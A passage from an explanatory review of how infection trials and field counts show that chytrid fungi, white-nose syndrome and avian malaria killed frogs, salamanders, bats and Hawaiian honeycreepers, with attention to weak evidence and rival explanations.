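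Like the frogs and toads, the caecilian did not become infected. Of 44 salamanders and newts from the Western Palearctic (Europe, North Africa and part of western Asia), 41 died. In 12 of the 24 salamander and newt species, the disease killed every infected animal.

Three Asian newt species did better: the Japanese fire-bellied newt, its relative *Cynops cyanurus* and the Vietnamese *Paramesotriton deloustali*. Seven animals from these species either cleared the infection or continued to carry it. The carriers fell ill repeatedly, so they were not fully tolerant, but they lived long enough to infect others. In a separate test, Japanese newts passed Bsal to fire salamanders by direct contact.

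American species varied widely in susceptibility. Mongabay's *New chytrid fungus may threaten hundreds of salamander species* (2014) reports that all the eastern red-spotted newts died. Results for the lungless salamanders, a family that contains about two-thirds of all salamander species, ranged from no detectable infection in one genus to death in another. Martel told Mongabay it was too early for a reliable estimate, but several hundred American species might be threatened if many proved even partly susceptible.

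The trial gave stronger evidence that Bsal can kill a species than that a species is safe. For nearly every species, the animals came from a single source population, so the researchers could not measure variation within species. The negative result for frogs needs particular caution now that Böning and colleagues have reported Bsal in captive frogs.

### One mosquito bite

Atkinson, Woods and colleagues (1995), in *Wildlife disease and conservation in Hawaii*, infected young ʻiʻiwi, a Hawaiian bird, with avian malaria by its natural route, mosquito bites. Some birds were bitten once and others several times, while a third group was kept uninfected. Malaria killed 90% of the birds bitten once, in line with the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's figure, and all of those bitten several times.

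The infected birds ate less and lost weight. The parasite multiplies in red blood cells and destroys them. In the birds that died, it had invaded more than 30% of these cells. These birds died of severe anaemia, with too few working red cells to carry enough oxygen. Nutmeg mannikins, small finches introduced to Hawaii from Asia, did not become infected when given the same strain.

One infective bite is the smallest dose a wild bird can receive, so the common objection that infection experiments use unrealistically large doses hardly applies here.

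Observed mortality was somewhat lower in other honeycreepers. Yorinks and Atkinson (2000), in *Effects of Malaria on Activity Budgets of Experimentally Infected Juvenile Apapane*, exposed eight young ʻapapane to one bite each, and five died within 20 to 32 days. Later work reports this as 63% mortality, but with only eight birds the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 91%, so the difference from the ʻiʻiwi is uncertain on these numbers alone. Atkinson, Dusek and colleagues (2000), in *Pathogenicity of Avian Malaria in Experimentally-Infected Hawaii Amakihi*, found similar mortality in a third honeycreeper, the Hawaiʻi ʻamakihi. In some of these birds, the parasite had entered up to half of the red cells.

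Birds that recover keep a light infection for a long time, so they remain part of the reservoir. *Serological responses and immunity to superinfection with avian malaria* reports that ʻamakihi with these lasting infections were immune to a second infection.

Honeycreepers seem to be the most vulnerable group. *Prevalence of pox like lesions and malaria* notes that native thrushes and the ʻelepaio, a native flycatcher, show some resistance. It lists several honeycreepers with high mortality, but the list includes both natural and experimental infections, and both malaria and avian pox, a viral disease. It therefore cannot show how many of them malaria alone would kill.

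### Bats that wake too often

When white-nose syndrome appeared, many biologists doubted that the fungus was its main cause. Fungi usually cause serious disease in mammals only when the immune system is already failing, and European bats carried this one without mass deaths.

Lorch, Meteyer and colleagues (2011) tested the fungus in *Experimental infection of bats with Geomyces destructans causes white-nose syndrome*, which uses its former scientific name. They took healthy little brown bats from a Wisconsin cave about 1,000 km outside the known range of the disease and kept them in dark refrigerators at about 6.5 °C. Each treated bat received half a million spores on one wing and the same number on its head. They ended the trial after 102 days and examined the wings under a microscope.

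| Group | Bats with white-nose lesions |
|---|---|
| Treated with cultured spores | 29 of 29 |
| Housed with naturally infected bats | 16 of 18 |
| Caged 1.3 cm from infected bats, without contact | 0 of 36 |
| Treated with a liquid without spores | 0 of 34 |

The researchers also grew the fungus again from the diseased bats, which satisfied Koch's postulates. The bats infected by contact developed the same lesions as the treated bats, so the large artificial dose does not explain the disease.

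But the infected bats did not die at a higher rate than the controls. Lorch and colleagues attribute this to the length of the trial. Mass deaths in the wild begin about 120 days after bats enter hibernation and peak at about 180 days. The researchers also had 25 bats that had caught the disease in the wild, and all died before the trial ended. If they had picked up the fungus in late September, they had lived with it for 110 to 205 days.

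In *Inoculation of bats with European Geomyces destructans supports the novel pathogen hypothesis*, Warnecke, Turner and colleagues (2012) found that both the European and the American strain did kill little brown bats. The infected bats were emaciated after three to four months. Three months is shorter than Lorch's 102-day trial, so the length of the trials may not account for the whole difference. The air in Lorch's refrigerators, at 82% relative humidity, was also drier than in the places where little brown bats usually hibernate, which may have slowed the fungus.

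The emaciation suggests how the disease kills. A hibernating bat lives on fat it stored in autumn. Between bouts of torpor it warms to normal body temperature for a few hours, and these arousals use up most of its winter fat. Warnecke's infected bats roused more and more often as the trial went on, while the controls did not. A wild bat that runs out of fat in February starves, because there are almost no insects to eat.

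It is less clear why infection wakes the bats. The fungus invades the thin skin of the wings, which helps control a bat's water balance. Bats with damaged wings may therefore lose water and wake from thirst, but neither trial tested that explanation directly.

### From dead animals to lost species

Researchers cannot run infection trials on extinct species. They can test relatives, but susceptibility can differ greatly within a family, as it does among the lungless salamanders. If the most susceptible species died out first, trials on the survivors will understate the disease's effect on the extinct ones.

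Berger and colleagues describe a case close to such a trial. In 1993, shortly before the sharp-snouted day frog vanished, biologists collected apparently healthy frogs of the species in Queensland for captive breeding. None of them survived, but there was no uninfected group for comparison, and the frogs may have been carrying the disease when they arrived.

Captivity can make an infection seem more or less deadly than it is in the wild. A caged bird has food within reach and no predators. Yorinks and Atkinson's infected ʻapapane spent less time flying, which could be fatal in a forest with cats and rats, so the death rate in the wild may be higher than the measured one. Stress could have the opposite effect. *Host Stress Response Is Important for the Pathogenesis* reports more of the stress hormone corticosterone in diseased green tree frogs than in infected frogs without symptoms. The disease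 may cause the higher levels, but it is also possible that stressed captives die of infections they would otherwise survive. Temperature can affect the results too, because Berger's team kept their frogs at 24 °C, which suits Bd, whereas a wild frog may be able to stop the fungus growing by warming itself in the sun.

Dosing is a bigger weakness in the amphibian trials than in the bird and bat trials. Few researchers know how many zoospores a wild frog or salamander is exposed to in a day, so a standard dose of 5,000 is better for ranking species by susceptibility than for predicting deaths in a pond.

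A population's losses depend on how many animals become infected as well as on the death rate per infection, so even an accurate death rate from the laboratory is not enough to calculate them. If malaria kills 90% of the birds it infects but infects only a tenth of the population each year, it kills 9% of the population annually, which many species could replace by breeding. If it infects every bird in one season, the same death rate means a loss of 90%.

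Retallick and colleagues (2004), in *Endemic Infection of the Amphibian Chytrid Fungus in a Frog Community Post-Decline*, followed individually marked frogs in Eungella National Park, Queensland. One species, the Eungella day frog, had disappeared from the park's rainforest streams in the mid-1980s, but biologists later found a few remnant populations. About 18% of the frogs sampled there in the 1990s carried the chytrid fungus Bd, yet the researchers found no consistent evidence that infected frogs survived less well than uninfected ones.

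## Outbreaks recorded in the field: frogs, salamanders and bats

The Eungella study began years after the frog populations had collapsed, so it could not show what Bd did when it first reached them. In a few places, biologists were already counting animals when a pathogen arrived. Their counts show whether the deaths followed its arrival, but something else, such as the weather, may have changed in the same season. To rule that out, biologists need counts from similar places that the pathogen had not yet reached.

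### El Copé, Panama

In December 1996 the biologist Karen Lips returned to a protected forest in Central America and found dozens of dead and dying frogs. She recalls in *Witnessing extinction in real time* that the weather was perfect for frogs and the habitat was intact. She eventually saw the same pattern at three sites in the region, and the infection seemed to be advancing across Panama from the northwest. In 1998 she began surveys at El Copé, a cloud forest in central Panama that lay in its path.

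Lips's team walked along 100-metre lines within a four-kilometre area, noting the amphibian species they saw and collecting samples (*Amphibians wiped out before they are discovered*, Scientific American). The samples contained no Bd until September 2004. Dead frogs appeared within weeks, and the outbreak lasted about four months. In *Emerging infectious disease and the loss of biodiversity*, Lips, Brem and colleagues (2006) linked the arrival of Bd to mass deaths across eight families of frogs and salamanders.

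The team knew of 63 species at the site before the outbreak. *30 Amphibian Species Wiped Out in Panama Forest* (Dell'Amore 2010) reports that 25 of them were missing from surveys between 2006 and 2008. Another nine had declined by 85% to 99%, according to Discover Magazine. The full loss was larger, because some species look so alike that nobody had told them apart. Andrew Crawford, Lips and their colleagues sequenced and compared a short standard stretch of DNA, known as a DNA barcode, from 297 of the collected specimens. They found 11 species that had no scientific name, five of which had already vanished from El Copé. The site had therefore lost 30 of its 74 species, or 41%.

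These are local extinctions, and several of the species survive elsewhere. A frog species that has declined by 99% is easy to miss, so a few of the 30 may have survived there undetected.

Longo, Lips and Zamudio (2023), in *Evolutionary ecology of host competence after a chytrid outbreak*, used swabs from 898 animals to examine which species disappeared. The chytrid fungus Bd was present on 72% of animals from species that disappeared and 48% of those from species that persisted. Animals whose larvae live in water were about four times as likely to carry the fungus as those that breed on land.

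The harlequin frog *Atelopus varius* was very common, and at the height of the outbreak 97% of those sampled carried Bd. Their average load was equivalent to 5,859 zoospores per swab, compared with 139 for a glass frog and 119 for a rain frog that both persisted. The harlequin frog had disappeared by 2005, but because it was so abundant and shed so much fungus, it probably infected many animals of other species first. Four to six years after the outbreak, the average load across all species had fallen below 100, but the surviving species had not regained their earlier numbers.

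A link between heavy infection and disappearance is expected if Bd killed the frogs, but it does not prove that Bd did, because the traits that expose a frog to Bd may also expose it to other dangers. Longo and colleagues predicted each species' chance of decline from its range and way of life, and they acknowledge that the same traits raise the risk from habitat loss and climate change.

The El Copé surveys covered one outbreak in one forest, with no matching forest without Bd for comparison. The best substitute for a control is Lips's prediction that the fungus would reach the site, which is why she chose it. A local drought or pesticide spill could have killed frogs in 2004, but neither would explain why the deaths coincided with an infection that biologists had already tracked across the country.

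### Yellow-legged frogs in the Sierra Nevada

Lakes in California's Sierra Nevada provide the controls missing at El Copé. *Dynamics of an emerging disease drive large-scale amphibian population extinctions* (Vredenburg, Knapp and colleagues, 2010) reports on mountain yellow-legged frogs in three lake basins, each with many separate populations. The researchers found no Bd in a basin until just before the deaths began. The fungus then spread from lake to lake at about 700 metres a year. Lakes still free of Bd had nearly the same weather and air pollution as their infected neighbours, but their frogs did not die off until the fungus arrived.

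The researchers swabbed the frogs' skin and measured the Bd DNA on each swab to estimate the infection load. Soon after the fungus reached a lake, nearly every frog carried it, but most were still alive. Mass deaths began only when loads rose to about 10,000 zoospores per swab. Many populations then died out.

This delay helps explain why the epidemic continued as frog numbers fell, although the simplest model predicts that it should have stopped. If the load on each frog doubles every week, it takes about 13 weeks to grow from one zoospore to 10,000. If the fungus needs five weeks to reach every frog in the lake, all of them will have been infected for about two months before the first one dies. Deaths then reduce the number of frogs, but there are no uninfected frogs left to protect. The doubling time is only illustrative, but Vredenburg and colleagues observed this order of events.

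*A Reservoir Species for the Emerging Amphibian Pathogen Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* reports surveys of two frog species in the same lakes, in Sixty Lake Basin, Kings Canyon National Park. Yellow-legged frogs lived in 31 water bodies in 2003 and in only nine by 2010, and they disappeared from north to south as Bd spread. Pacific chorus frogs remained in all 26 of the water bodies where they had lived in 2003 and colonised one more.

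Eight of the 12 chorus frogs tested in 2009 carried Bd. In the laboratory, several carried 10,000 zoospores or more, which would have killed a yellow-legged frog. Chorus frogs could therefore keep infecting the last yellow-legged frogs in a lake. Their survival is also evidence against a general poisoning of the water, although the two species might differ in sensitivity to a pollutant.

Farther north, around Yosemite, the same yellow-legged frogs live with Bd. *Pathogen invasion history elucidates contemporary host pathogen dynamics* reports that 60% to 75% of frogs there carry the fungus, but with loads below one zoospore per swab. No one has recorded a mass die-off in that area. The likely explanation is that the fungus has a different history there. If Bd arrived decades earlier, today's frogs may descend from the survivors of an unrecorded outbreak. Studying only the Yosemite frogs could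 therefore give the false impression that Bd is harmless to the species.

The frogs in these mountains had been declining for a century before Bd arrived, partly because people stocked the lakes with trout, which eat tadpoles and young frogs. Counts from before and after its arrival show that Bd eliminated many of the remaining populations.

### Fire salamanders in the Netherlands and Belgium

The Dutch population in which researchers discovered Bsal lives in a wood called Bunderbos. Researchers from Ghent University began following another population, at Robertville in eastern Belgium, in 2014, immediately after the first signs of infection. That population fell by about 90% and did not recover during the two-year study.

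Adults were at the highest risk, probably because they touch one another when they court and fight. Their deaths also removed the animals that could have bred replacements. The survivors were no more resistant than before. Salamanders cured by heat treatment could catch Bsal again and die of it, so a vaccine based on exposure to the fungus looked unpromising.

The Ghent researchers also found that Bsal could persist in more places than earlier trials had suggested. Alpine newts can survive light infections, and midwife toads can carry the fungus without falling ill. Both can infect fire salamanders. The fungus also remained infective in soil. In TheScienceBreaker's *How a fungus causes the collapse of salamander populations*, a member of the team concludes that the findings rule out controlling an outbreak by vaccination or by eradicating the fungus.

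Most of the infected populations that biologists continued to watch lasted longer than all this suggested. In *Divergent population responses following salamander mass mortalities and declines*, Erens, Preissler and colleagues (2023) compared four early outbreak sites with 40 uninfected populations in Flanders and two more between the outbreaks. Three of the four infected populations still existed when the study ended in 2020, including the one at Bunderbos, about a decade after its collapse began.

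Surveyors found between 0.14 and 3.93 surviving salamanders per kilometre walked at the outbreak sites in an average year, fewer than at 95% of the uninfected sites. No uninfected population declined as steeply, so a general bad period for salamanders cannot explain the collapses, though the outbreak sites might have differed from the others in some way that nobody measured.

The fourth population, at Putberg in the Netherlands, apparently died out. Surveyors last saw a living salamander there in 2013 and found neither adults nor larvae up to 2020. People had probably introduced this population, and it was already small before the outbreak. Its loss matches the models' prediction that small populations are the most likely to disappear, but one case is weak support.

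The fire salamander population at Robertville may persist only temporarily. Between 2018 and 2020 the researchers found young adults there, but no larvae, juveniles or large adults. Elsewhere they had recorded 201 instances of males fighting, pairs courting or females depositing larvae, mostly by salamanders longer than 150 millimetres, and few animals of that size were left at Robertville. The remaining group also lived on rough, open ground, whereas fire salamanders usually prefer deciduous forest. The unusual habitat may have protected them from infection, or they may have been the last ones alive by chance.

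Bsal itself became hard to find. It was detected on one of 61 salamanders at Bunderbos in 2018, and at none of the outbreak sites in 2019. Someone who first visited Robertville in 2019 would have found a few salamanders in an unusual place and no sign of the disease that had killed the rest. The same problem affects any extinction that biologists began to investigate only after the deaths had stopped.

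### Winter counts of bats

Hibernating bats are unusually easy to count because thousands may hang in one cave for months. State biologists in the northeastern United States had counted them in winter for decades before white-nose syndrome appeared. Frick and colleagues (2010) used the records for the little brown bat in *An emerging disease causes regional population collapse of a common North American bat species*. Before the disease arrived, the bat's numbers had been growing by an average of about 7% a year across 22 caves and mines. At infected sites, they fell by an average of 73% a year.

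The disease spread from New York and had reached Tennessee, Ontario and Quebec by 2010. In March 2016 hikers found a sick little brown bat near Seattle, about 2,100 kilometres west of the nearest known occurrence of the fungus. That is much farther than these bats normally travel between summer and winter, so people may have carried spores there. Because the fungus arrived at different times in different places, biologists could compare infected sites with sites it had not yet reached, as with the frogs in the Sierra Nevada.

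Turner, Reeder and Coleman (2011), in *A five-year assessment of mortality and geographic spread of white-nose syndrome*, compared bat counts before and after infection at 42 sites in five states. The total fell by 88%, from 412,340 to 49,579, but the decline varied greatly by species.

| Species | Decline in winter count |
|---|---|
| Northern long-eared bat | 98% |
| Little brown bat | 91% |
| Tricolored bat | 75% |
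| Indiana bat | 72% |
| Big brown bat | 41% |
| Eastern small-footed bat | 12% |

*The scope and severity of white-nose syndrome on hibernating bats in North America* (Cheng et al., 2021) covered a much larger area than earlier counts, using records from more than 200 sites in 27 US states and two Canadian provinces between 1995 and 2018. Northern long-eared, little brown and tricolored bats had each declined by more than 90% at sites with the fungus. Indiana and big brown bats had declined less, but still substantially. In 2022 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service classified the northern long-eared bat as endangered, citing declines of 97% to 100% in affected populations.

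Winter counts can exaggerate a loss if bats move to caves that nobody visits. They are least reliable for the northern long-eared bat, which squeezes into cracks where surveyors miss it. However, surveyors found many dead bats, and summer recordings of bat calls also declined in New York, so movement between caves explains little of the overall decline.

### Why these bats are not extinct

Frick and colleagues calculated that the little brown bat had a 99% chance of disappearing from the Northeast within 16 years if deaths continued at the observed rates. Losses have since slowed in some of the surviving colonies, and the species still hibernates in the region now that the 16 years have passed.

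The large starting population also helped. Frick and colleagues estimated that the region had about 6.5 million bats before the disease, so even a 99% loss would leave 65,000.

The figures above 90% apply to infected sites, not to the whole range of each species. Cheng and colleagues estimated that the disease affected 79% of the northern long-eared bat's range but only 36% of the little brown bat's, which extends to Alaska. The fungus has continued to spread since then, so part of the difference was only a delay. But the fungus also needs cold skin to grow on, and bats in mild regions may spend less time in torpor, when their skin is cold. Some northern long-eared bats on the Atlantic coast spend the winter outside caves, where they are less likely to encounter the fungus. In infected caves, temperature and humidity also affect how fast it grows.

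Little brown bats would recover slowly, because a female usually has only one pup a year. At the growth rate before the disease, a population that had lost 90% of its bats would need about 34 years to return to its former size, even if white-nose syndrome killed no more of them.

### Bat losses, insecticides and infant deaths

North American bats eat large numbers of insects, including crop pests. In *The economic impacts of ecosystem disruptions*, the economist Eyal Frank (2024) examined whether farmers used more insecticide after white-nose syndrome killed bats, and whether this harmed people. He compared changes in US counties after the disease arrived with changes over the same years in counties where it had not yet been detected. This method, difference-in-differences, removes the effects of fixed differences between counties and of nationwide changes. It assumes that the two groups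 would have followed similar trends without the disease.

Insecticide use rose by about 31% in the affected counties compared with the others. Infant mortality from causes other than accidents and homicide rose by about 8%, or 1,334 additional deaths between 2006 and 2017 by Frank's estimate. By these figures, each 1% increase in insecticide use raised infant mortality by about 0.25%.

The method is strong because a bat disease spreads for reasons that have little to do with farming or medicine. The first step is also plausible, since farmers who lose natural pest control have a reason to spray. But the study did not measure how many bats each county had lost, or how much insecticide any mother or baby had absorbed. Its figures for insecticide use were estimates from farm surveys, not records of what each farmer sprayed.

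White-nose syndrome also did not reach counties at random. It spread early through the caves and mines of the Appalachians, a region that suffered badly from the opioid epidemic in those years. Frank tested opioids, unemployment and other rival explanations and reported that none accounted for the increase, but a cause he did not measure could still have followed the same route. He also found that crop revenue fell by nearly 29%, which seems very large for the loss of one group of insect-eaters and might reflect other changes in farming.

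The evidence that insecticide use rose is therefore stronger than the evidence for the number of infant deaths. Measuring insecticide residues in pregnant women before and after local bat colonies collapsed would test the link more directly. Amphibian losses may also have affected people. Longo and colleagues cite research linking the declines in Central America to more mosquito-borne disease.

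## Avian malaria in Hawaii: mountain comparisons and mosquito releases

Nobody was counting Hawaii's forest birds when malaria reached them, so biologists cannot compare numbers from before and after its arrival, as they did for frogs in the Sierra Nevada. Instead, they compare birds at different altitudes. Mosquitoes and the malaria parasite both need warmth, so if malaria keeps honeycreepers out of the lowlands, the birds should survive on slopes too cold for the disease and be missing from similar forest lower down.

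### Why cool slopes protect birds

The parasite has to mature inside a mosquito before the mosquito can infect a bird, and it matures slowly in the cold. Seidl and colleagues cite earlier work on Hawaiian mosquitoes that already had parasites in the gut wall. At 29 °C, 98% of these mosquitoes also had the infective form in their salivary glands, but at 17 °C only 21% did.

In their own experiment, 820 mosquitoes fed on infected canaries and then lived at one of four temperatures. At 28 °C, the infection had spread beyond the gut in 39% of them after eight days. At 20 °C, it had spread in 29% after 18 days. In the wild, these mosquitoes live about ten days on average. If they die at a constant rate, 45% survive eight days and 17% survive 18 days. So about 18% of the mosquitoes that bite an infected bird at 28 °C would live long enough to develop a spreading infection, compared with 5% at 20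 °C. This is a rough estimate, because mosquitoes may live longer in cool air.

Transmission follows the same gradient across the islands. *Ecology and conservation biology of avian malaria* describes constant infection in warm lowland forests, seasonal infection at middle altitudes and refuges from the disease on cool high slopes. Most honeycreepers, especially the endangered ones, now live only above 1,500 metres, as Freed, Cann and colleagues (2005) note in *Increase in Avian Malaria at Upper Elevation in Hawai‘i*.

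Farms, towns and introduced plants are also mostly in the lowlands, so birds might be missing there for reasons unrelated to mosquitoes.

### Surveys and caged birds

Warner (1968), in *The Role of Introduced Diseases in the Extinction of the Endemic Hawaiian Avifauna*, looked for places where the forest stayed much the same as the altitude changed. In late 1959 he surveyed two of the few stretches of native forest that still reached below 600 metres, one near Hilo on the island of Hawaii and the other on eastern Maui. As he went uphill, honeycreepers appeared rather abruptly at about 600 metres, although the forest looked much the same above and below that height. Mosquito numbers fell steeply at around the same height.

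Laysan, a remote sand island, is low-lying but has no mosquitoes. A honeycreeper called the Laysan finch was common there, so low altitude by itself does not exclude these birds.

Warner also experimented by moving birds into the lowlands. In 1959 he took Laysan finches to Lihue, near sea level on Kauai. He put 13 in an outdoor cage that mosquitoes could enter and kept another 13 in a screened room. All the outdoor birds had died by the end of the sixteenth night, while all the indoor birds stayed healthy. In 1961 he brought eight honeycreepers of three species down from about 1,200 metres on Kauai, and all eight had acute malaria within ten days. He exposed 11 Japanese white-eyes, an introduced songbird, at the same time. Only one became infected, and its infection was light.

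The first finch died after five nights. The ʻapapane that Yorinks and Atkinson infected with a single bite took at least 20 days to die, so something besides malaria may have contributed to the early deaths. Warner thought that the finches also lost a harmful amount of blood to the mosquitoes. The eight mountain birds also developed what looked like avian pox, a virus that the same mosquitoes carry. His trials show that lowland mosquitoes are deadly to honeycreepers, but the later single-bite experiments are better evidence that malaria alone can kill them.

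Warner found no malaria in 32 wild honeycreepers sampled above 1,000 metres and concluded that the mountain populations were normally free of it. He was looking for parasites under a microscope. DNA tests by Seidl and colleagues show that infected native birds typically carry about one parasite for every 37,000 red blood cells, so an infection is very easy to miss on a slide. Some of Warner's mountain birds may well have had light infections.

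van Riper, van Riper and colleagues (1986), in *The Epizootiology and Ecological Significance of Malaria in Hawaiian Land Birds*, sampled birds more systematically. Between 1977 and 1980 they took blood at 16 sites on the island of Hawaii, from sea level to the tree line. They found malaria at every altitude. It was most common at middle altitudes, where the ranges of mosquitoes and native birds overlapped most. The lowlands had plenty of mosquitoes but few native birds left to infect.

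They also found that malaria was less common in dry forests than in wetter ones, and that native birds lived at lower altitudes in the dry forests. Temperature cannot easily explain this pattern. Mosquitoes breed in standing water, so a dry slope can be warm and still have little malaria. If honeycreepers simply preferred cool air, we would not expect them to live lower down on dry slopes.

### The shrinking refuge on Kauai

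Kauai barely reaches 1,600 metres, so it has almost no land above the altitude where most honeycreepers now survive. Its rarest forest birds live on the Alakaʻi Plateau, in an area of about 60 square kilometres. In *Collapsing avian community on a Hawaiian island* (2016), Paxton, Camp and colleagues analysed bird counts made on the plateau between 1981 and 2012.

*Loss of cultural song diversity and the convergence of songs*, a study of how the songs of three Kauai honeycreepers have changed, gives the declines for each species.

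| Species | Fall in density, 1981–2012 | Fall in abundance, 2000–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Kauaʻi ʻamakihi | 16% | 91% |
| ʻAnianiau | 17% | 57% |
| ʻAkekeʻe | 48% | 98% |

Both columns refer to the birds' core ranges, and they are hard to reconcile. If the ʻamakihi lost 91% of its numbers after 2000 but only 16% over the whole period, it must have increased about ninefold before 2000, unless the two figures come from different areas or methods. Every figure shows a decline, but the exact size of the collapse is uncertain. The ranges of the three species also shrank, from 13,200–43,400 hectares in 1968 to 5,114–9,841 hectares.

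Malaria became more common on Kauai during roughly the same years. Glad (2015) reports that a higher proportion of forest birds was infected in 2007–2013 than in 1994–1997, and that researchers had found southern house mosquito larvae. Freed and colleagues found that infection had also risen at 1,900 metres on the island of Hawaii. If warming is letting malaria spread uphill, Kauai's birds would run out of safe forest first because they have no higher ground to move to.

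The match in timing is good evidence that malaria caused the declines, but the Kauai study had no similar malaria-free plateau for comparison. Paxton and colleagues think that invasive weeds and competition from introduced birds could also have contributed. They predicted several extinctions within decades if the declines continued.

That now looks optimistic for the ʻakikiki, a small grey-and-white honeycreeper. In 2012 there were about 468 ʻakikiki and 945 ʻakekeʻe left, according to The Wildlife Society's *Hawaiian honeycreepers on the verge of collapse*. By 2023 field biologists knew of only five wild ʻakikiki. On Maui, about 130 kiwikiu, or Maui parrotbills, remained in 2024. *2024 joint BMC Ecology and Evolution and BMC Zoology image competition* describes how biologists caught several pairs that year to start a captive population, because mosquitoes had reached the slopes where the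 birds lived.

### The dating problem

The altitude comparisons show that malaria now keeps honeycreepers out of warm forests. Whether it also caused the great losses of the nineteenth century depends on when it arrived, and the evidence for that date is poor.

In 1902 the ornithologist Henry Henshaw described large areas of forest on the island of Hawaii that had lost their native birds within a few years, even though there had been little logging and the trees still produced nectar and fruit. He had also found scores of dead birds near the coast after winter storms. Warner thought the storms had driven the birds down to where mosquitoes lived, and that malaria had killed those without pox sores. But nobody had examined their blood, and Warner acknowledged there was no direct historical evidence of malaria's effects.

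Malaria's arrival in Hawaii is hard to date. Researchers first found the parasite in native birds in the late 1930s, but Warner wrote in 1968 that nobody had yet reported it in wild honeycreepers. The earlier finds may have come from other native birds, or Warner may have missed them. Jarvi, Atkinson and Fleischer (2001), in *Immunogenetics and Resistance to Avian Malaria in Hawaiian Honeycreepers*, also find malaria's arrival much harder to date than that of pox, whose sores naturalists were describing by the 1890s.

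The main rival explanation is rats. I. A. E. Atkinson, a New Zealand scientist (not the Atkinson who ran the malaria experiments), proposed it in *A Reassessment of Factors, Particularly Rattus rattus L., That Influenced the Decline* (1977). He used early naturalists' reports to date the main decline on each island.

| Island | Main decline of forest birds | Years from the mosquito's arrival in 1826 to the start |
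|---|---|---|
| Oahu | about 1873–1887 | 47 |
| Hawaii | 1892–1900 | 66 |
| Molokai | 1893–1907 | 67 |
| Maui | 1894–1901 | 68 |
| Kauai | 1900–1920 | 74 |
| Lanai | 1926–1932 | 100 |

The mosquitoes landed on Maui, yet birds remained abundant there for almost seventy years. Atkinson thought this delay was too long for mosquitoes to have caused the birds' later decline. Cattle, goats, cats and forest clearing were not new in the 1890s either, but the roof rat might have been. It climbs trees and eats eggs and nestlings, and naturalists who listed Hawaii's mammals in 1816, 1825 and 1840 did not mention it. Atkinson inferred that it reached Oahu in the 1870s and then spread from island to island.

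Roof rats can destroy a bird population quickly. They escaped from ships at Midway in 1943 and eliminated the Laysan finches there within 18 months. But the order in which they reached the main islands is part of Atkinson's hypothesis, so the match between the rats' arrival and bird declines is weaker evidence than it first appears.

Atkinson's other objections relied on Warner's mosquito limit of about 600 metres. He pointed out that several birds that declined had never been recorded below that height, and that higher forests on Oahu, Molokai and Lanai had not protected their birds. Van Riper and colleagues later showed that malaria occurs up to the tree line, which largely answers the second objection. Oahu's highest peak is only 1,228 metres, so the island probably never had a secure refuge.

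But the objection about timing has held up. Van Riper and colleagues themselves concluded that malaria probably did not become epidemic on the island of Hawaii until after about 1920. If they are right, most of the decline there happened a generation too early for malaria to have caused it.

Mosquitoes could still have harmed birds earlier by spreading pox. Naturalists of the 1890s saw many birds with swollen feet and missing toes, though they noted that some of these birds seemed to suffer little. Atkinson also accepted that disease could explain the decline if a new disease or a new vector had arrived in the last third of the nineteenth century. *Transcriptional response of individual Hawaiian Culex quinquefasciatus mosquitoes* reports that mosquitoes from the southwest Pacific eventually replaced the original American ones. They might be such a vector, but only if they arrived in the 1870s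 or 1880s.

A disease limited by temperature is a simpler explanation than predators for why honeycreepers stop abruptly at 600 metres within similar forest. Atkinson's own sources record cats above 2,000 metres and mongooses above 3,000 metres on Maui and Hawaii, so these predators are unlikely to be the reason. Roof rats could be the cause only if they were much more common below 600 metres.

### Which extinctions malaria can explain

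The largest group of Hawaiian bird losses predates the arrival of mosquitoes. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* counts 55 endemic bird species that disappeared between Polynesian settlement and the arrival of Europeans in 1778. In *Limiting Factors Affecting Hawaiian Native Birds*, van Riper and Scott (2001) attribute much of this loss to settlers burning forest for farmland, in some areas as high as 1,500 metres.

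Disease may have contributed to the loss of birds that vanished between 1826 and the 1880s, but there is no record of it. The kioea, a large nectar-eating bird of the island of Hawaii, was last recorded in about 1859, and even Atkinson accepted that disease might have contributed to its decline. Pox, malaria or loss of forest could have caused such a disappearance, and the few surviving reports don't show which was responsible.

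Malaria is unlikely to have caused the extinction of the greater and lesser koa finches. Naturalists recorded them only between 1,530 and 1,835 metres, which is high for effective transmission in today's climate. Both disappeared from western Hawaii in the 1890s, before the date that van Riper and colleagues give for the epidemic. The finches could have caught malaria if they moved downhill in winter, as other honeycreepers did, but nobody recorded them doing so.

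The case for malaria is much stronger in losses after about 1920. The naturalist George Munro lived on Lanai for twenty years and saw its birds hold steady or increase until 1923, when a town was built. By 1932 they were declining fast, although the forest was still intact. Munro blamed diseases carried by the townspeople's poultry. Lanai is low enough for mosquitoes to reach all its forest, so malaria fits the decline well. Atkinson instead attributed it to the late arrival of roof rats.

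Freed and colleagues hold malaria largely responsible for the wave of extinctions and declines that began by the 1920s, but *Avian malaria in Hawaiian forest birds* (2015) calls the evidence for its historical role ample but circumstantial. Of the 46 forest bird species alive in 1778, 21 survived in 2015, one of them only in captivity, according to *Large-Scale Range Collapse of Hawaiian Forest Birds under Climate Change*. Malaria may have been the main cause of some of the 25 extinctions, most plausibly of birds that lived in wet forest at low and middle altitudes and survived into the 1920s. For most of the others, it was no more than a contributing cause. Van Riper and Scott argue more generally that an endangered species almost never has a single limiting factor.

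### Lightly infected birds keep malaria going

A study by Seidl and colleagues, published in *Nature Communications* in February 2026, helps explain why malaria is so hard to escape. They tested 4,218 blood samples from 34 bird species, collected at 78 forest sites on four islands between 2015 and 2022. They found the parasite in 1,275 samples from 28 species. Many of the sites with infected birds were above 1,700 metres, although those birds may have been infected lower down.

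In the canary experiment, birds with very few parasites could still infect mosquitoes. At 24 °C, 18% of the mosquitoes that bit a bird with one infected red cell in a million had a spreading infection ten days later. For a bird with one infected red cell in ten, the figure was 44%. A 100,000-fold increase in parasites made the bird only about 2.4 times as infectious.

The long, mild stage of the disease therefore contributes more to transmission than the short, severe one. An ʻamakihi or ʻapapane is slightly less infectious to each mosquito during the mild stage, but that stage lasts for the rest of the bird's life, 13 to 25 times as long as the severe stage. Seidl and colleagues estimate that these birds infect 9 to 14 times as many mosquitoes during the mild stage as during the severe one, so a bird that survives the severe stage spreads the parasite more than one that dies.

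Some species contribute far more to transmission than others because mosquitoes bite them more often. House finches, which people introduced from North America, made up about 3% of the birds at the sites where they occurred but accounted for an estimated 30% of transmission. White-eyes made up 34% of the birds across all the sites but accounted for only 9% of transmission. In 1961, Warner had noticed that five to ten times as many mosquitoes gathered on sleeping honeycreepers in his cages as on white-eyes, which tuck their faces into their feathers and crouch over their feet.

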